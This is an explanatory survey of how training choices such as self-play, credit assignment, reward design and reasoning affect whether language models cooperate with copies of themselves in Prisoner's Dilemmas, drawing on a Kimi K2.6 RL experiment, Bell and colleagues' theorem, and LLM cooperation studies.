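Training an agent against copies of itself can determine whether it cooperates with a copy at all, as well as which conventions it learns. Two methods that use the same game and payoffs can have opposite results, depending on whether training credits the reward to a single action or to the whole policy that produced it.

### Crediting actions and crediting policies

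Suppose Bill's agent cooperates with probability *q* and Rose's with probability *r*, and they pick their moves independently. Bill's agent earns 1 − *q* + 2*r* on average, because cooperating always costs it 1 and Rose's cooperation always brings it 2. If the agents are copies, *r* equals *q* and each earns 1 + *q*.

Reinforcement learning usually samples actions and strengthens those that earned more. The partner's *r* stays the same while training collects a batch of samples, so the cooperative samples earn 1 less on average than the others, and training lowers *q*. Because the partner is a copy, *r* falls as well, and both agents earn less. This repeats with each batch, and *q* heads towards 0. A run that starts with *q* at 0.9 begins with an average payoff of 1.9 and ends near 1, even though every update favoured the action that earned more.

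A developer could instead create several versions of the agent, let each one play a copy of itself, and keep the version that earns most. A version with *q* = 0.6 earns 1.6 and a version with *q* = 0.4 earns 1.4, so the developer keeps the more cooperative one. Per unit increase in *q*, the agent still loses 1, but it now gains 2 because the partner's *q* rises too. Repeated selection therefore drives *q* to 1.

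Selection favours cooperation only when a version meets copies of itself in more than half of its games, the same threshold as for platforms that match similar agents. When the two versions in the example play each other, the less cooperative one earns 1.8 and the other earns 1.2.

A developer can also change the reward so that each copy receives the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating then adds 1 to that sum whatever the partner does, so ordinary action-by-action learning pushes *q* up. But this trains the agent to value the total, as a prosocial agent does, rather than to reason superrationally. Selection in self-play has a similar weakness. An agent that has met only its own copies has never had a reason to defect, so it may also cooperate with a stranger that exploits it.

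### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copy

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post from August 2026, tests the action-by-action case on a large language model. The researchers wrote 32 one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in which Kimi K2.6 faced another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. Some were stories about rival shopkeepers, climbers or fishing crews. Others hid the choice in a trivial task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

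Kimi answered each prompt 16 times per training step. The researchers graded every answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced answers that beat the group's average and discouraged the rest. If 12 of the 16 cooperated in the cap game, each cooperator would average 1.47 and each defector 2.6, against a group average of 1.75. Every defecting answer would therefore become more likely. If all 16 made the same choice, none would beat the average, so the update would change nothing.

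Kimi's average reward fell during training, which converged after 70 steps. In a sample from the last step, Kimi still recognised that the other shopkeeper was the same model. It inferred that both would follow the dominant strategy, and it cut its price.

The change spread well beyond the games. Kimi named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before, and it called cooperating with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts and three were abstract.

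Kimi still answered just under 90% of DTBench's factual questions correctly, so a general loss of skill does not explain the shift. Kimi also expressed the new view inconsistently. After training, none of 20 answers said that LessWrong, whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. Kimi's written reasoning moves towards the forum's view and ends up agreeing with it.

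This is good evidence that such training can change a model's views, but it comes from comparing one model before and after one kind of training. A parallel run that rewarded cooperation would show more clearly that defecting was the cause. The payoffs also made defection easier to find. In half of the prompts, a lone defector earned 10, mutual cooperation 1, mutual defection 0 and a lone cooperator −1. Two copies that cooperate with probability *q* then average 9*q* − 8*q*² each, which peaks at *q* = 9/16. Even a superrational model should therefore defect fairly often in these games, and training could reinforce those defections.

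The post's author thinks it very unlikely that companies train their models in games this close to a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, and expects similar pressure in ordinary multi-agent training to be weaker, noisier and possibly easy to override. In the comments, someone who helped develop DTBench takes the evidential leanings of today's stronger models as a sign that companies are not yet doing much training of this kind. The post's author adds that developers probably reward a team's combined result when they train groups of subagents. Another commenter expects commercial pressure to produce only cooperation that is profitable for the developer, which would make one company's copies cooperate with each other without making them superrational towards anyone else's agents.

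The post also suggests ways to protect a cooperative default. A developer could first teach the model to pick the policy it would want every copy to follow. In the cap game that policy is always to cooperate, so training would have no defecting answers to reinforce. This works less well where the best common policy is random, as in the prompts with a payoff of 10, because some answers will defect. Giving the model an outside source of random numbers might help, because it could then follow a fixed rule for each number. Alternatively, the developer could tell the model to reason causally during these games, in the hope that it stops doing so once the instruction is removed. The post offers both as ideas for later experiments.

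### Learning rules that act causally

The result for Kimi fits an older theorem from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward and come to choose the action with the highest estimate, in environments where the reward also depends directly on the agent's policy. For example, suppose a self-driving car tries careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days these are, so careful driving looks good. Once the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn this and cut it off.

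Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under it is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. In a symmetric game against a partner with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. Always defecting is therefore ratifiable in the cap game, but always cooperating is not. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

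The theorem has limits that a designer could use. It applies only to learners that keep trying every action. A learner that stops trying defection may never find out how much reward it brings, and can then settle on always cooperating. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on any policy. In one puzzle, Death waits in whichever of two cities it predicts the agent will choose. The agent's best policy is to toss a coin, but a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action never arrives at that policy.

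Language models mostly learn through a different family of methods, which adjust the probabilities of answers directly. Participants in the discussion of the Kimi experiment argue that the common ones, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, all push towards defection because every sample in a batch comes from the same weights. This makes *q* constant within the batch, so a cooperative sample gives no information about how often the copy cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that agents learning independently in one-shot dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

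An evidential agent that knew its own *q* exactly would be in the same position, and it would defect too. It can have a reason to cooperate only if it is uncertain about *q*, and even then it may defect. Suppose it considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that its copy cooperates is then 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 1.33 and defecting 1.67, so it still defects. If it instead thinks *q* is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, it can infer its copy's choice from its own, so it cooperates. Training a model to reason evidentially therefore does not guarantee cooperation between copies that choose at random, and a model that has seen statistics on its own behaviour has less reason to cooperate.

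### Learning rules that act evidentially

Conitzer and Oesterheld list several learning methods whose results look more like evidential decision theory. One is from *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which tested basic reinforcement learners on Newcomb's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners came to choose the actions with the highest expected utility, and the paper suggests adding techniques from causal decision theory where that is undesirable.

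Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce either result, depending on what the other side's behaviour is tied to. Bell and colleagues assume a predictor that knows the policy. They note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and that standard learning theory then applies. In the cap game, a learner that tracks average rewards will then cooperate if its partner matches its actual move more than three quarters of the time, the same condition under which an EDT agent cooperates.

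For the same reason, whether a developer gives two copies the same random numbers could determine what they learn. Copies with the same prompt and the same random numbers always make the same move, so cooperating earns 2, defecting earns 1, and action-by-action training favours cooperation. Copies with separate random numbers match only at the rate set by *q*, and training favours defection. The Kimi experiment paired separately sampled answers.

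The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) analysed agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and showed that either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's can determine what the agent does, depending on the situation. For example, suppose an evidential overseer scores an agent's move in a game against its copy before seeing the copy's move, and gives cooperation 2 and defection 1. Even an agent that reasons causally will cooperate, because its move causes the score. If the overseer instead waits and awards the points from the game, cooperation loses this advantage. A developer who has another model judge an agent's choices may therefore pass on that model's decision theory.

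Training could also evaluate policies rather than actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' theorem as a reason to do this and builds an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. Those problems have a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so extending the method to language models would be a large step. Conitzer and Oesterheld treat it as an open question whether learning agents can cooperate with near-copies in complex settings where the players' positions differ.

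### Does training models to reason make them defect?

Developers usually train reasoning models on single-agent tasks, such as mathematics and programming. Two 2025 studies found that the resulting models were less cooperative, although the training was unrelated to games against copies. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran each model 100 times in one-shot games.

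| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in a public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

These are released models, so the two in a pair may differ in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason or answer directly, and its behaviour barely changed between the two modes, so long deliberation does not always lead to defection.

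Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step, which is closer to a controlled test because the model's weights stay the same. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it reasoned in fifteen steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision lowered cooperation by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from a selfish goal included in the steps.

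Reasoning models could also profit at others' expense. In mixed groups of four that played ten rounds of a public goods game, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o gradually cooperated less in these groups, while o1 cooperated somewhat more. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points and all-o1 groups averaged 740, so a user would have preferred the group of cooperators.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven agents 20 tokens per round and let them pay to punish or reward one another. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for. Average contributions to a shared pool ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens for traditional models and from 5.4 to 12.6 for reasoning models. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting, contributions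 varied widely and the agents earned less than if they had all free-ridden, presumably because they punished each other.

Later tests suggest that the amount of reasoning matters less than these studies implied. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected in one-shot dilemmas with reasoning on or off. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models from seven developers and found that a model's developer predicted how much it cooperated. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated even after the other player defected, whereas GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time.

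Reasoning may instead make cooperation more conditional. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that, in a repeated game, reasoning models (including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, but the emotion a partner expressed made no significant difference. An agent that responds this way is harder to exploit than GPT-4o was.

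The history a model reasons over can also affect whether it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw eighty. Replacing the record with invented cooperative moves largely restored cooperation, and removing written reasoning often made the decline smaller.

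Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With eighty past rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, although all the examples came from one of them. The researchers chose examples for their reasoning rather than their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so Mistral may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. A patient self-interested agent would also cooperate in these games, because another round almost always followed. The training therefore strengthened reciprocity, and its results are little evidence about one-shot games.

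### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

Some learning methods estimate how an agent's behaviour will change what its partner learns, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites examples ranging from LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, to several from 2024.

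This approach cannot produce cooperation in a single round of the cap game. Rose's agent loses 1 by cooperating whatever Bill's agent does, so learning moves it towards defection at the same rate for every value of *q*. Bill's agent cannot influence that learning, so taking it into account makes no difference.

Self-interested agents can learn to cooperate when the game is repeated. Suppose that when Rose's agent cooperates, Bill's agent becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round, by an amount *c*. Rose's agent then loses 1 now and gains 2*c* later, so its learning favours cooperation once *c* exceeds one half. A LOLA agent in Bill's position, unlike an ordinary learner, takes into account that reciprocating teaches Rose's agent to cooperate. Pairs of LOLA agents learned strategies like tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

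These methods often assume that the partner is an ordinary learner that makes no such calculation, which is false when both sides use the same method. One proposed solution is to use agents that predict their own choices, since each can model a partner that is modelling it. Another is to train agents against a varied pool of partners, as Weis and colleagues did, which doesn't require a built-in assumption about how partners learn. Either kind of learner can be purely self-interested, and the cooperation that LOLA produces depends on partners meeting again.

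### Design choices and their effects

Developers make many of these choices for other reasons, such as cost or performance on a single-agent task, so a default may emerge without anyone choosing it. The table lists which default each choice favours and the kind of supporting evidence.

| Choice | Option | Pushes towards | Does it rest on experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Agent's own points | Self-interest | Yes, for Kimi K2.6 against copies |
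| Reward | Sum of both agents' points | Cooperation with anyone | No, derivation only |
| Reward | Overseer's judgement of the move | The overseer's decision theory | No, theory only |
| Credit | Single actions, with the partner held fixed | Self-interest | Yes, and a proof by Bell and colleagues |
| Credit | Whole policies that play their own copies | Cooperation, at least with copies | No, derivation only |
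| Random numbers | Same numbers for both copies | Cooperation with copies | No, derivation only |
| Partners in training | Copies only | Conventions that may fail with others | Yes, in Diplomacy |
| Partners in training | Varied pool | Conditional cooperation in repeated games | Yes, with small networks |
| Learning method | Takes the partner's learning into account | Reciprocity in repeated games | Yes, with small networks |
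| Reasoning | More steps before acting | Often defection, but results conflict | Yes, mostly comparisons of finished models |
| Reasoning | Examples that consider long-term effects | Reciprocity in repeated games | Yes, for one small model |
| Information about the partner | High similarity score | Superrational cooperation | Yes, in six of nine models |
| Information about the partner | Long record of past rounds | Less cooperation in many cases | Yes, in 18 of 28 combinations |
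| Instructions | Maximise your own points | Defection in one-shot games | Yes, in several studies |
| Instructions | Maximise the group's total | Cooperation with anyone | Yes, in five models |
| Models on the two sides | Same model | Superrational cooperation, if the agents expect matching choices | Yes, though results vary by model |
| Models on the two sides | Different models | Self-interest, unless the agents have evidence that their choices match | Partly, since models also cooperated with correlated strangers |
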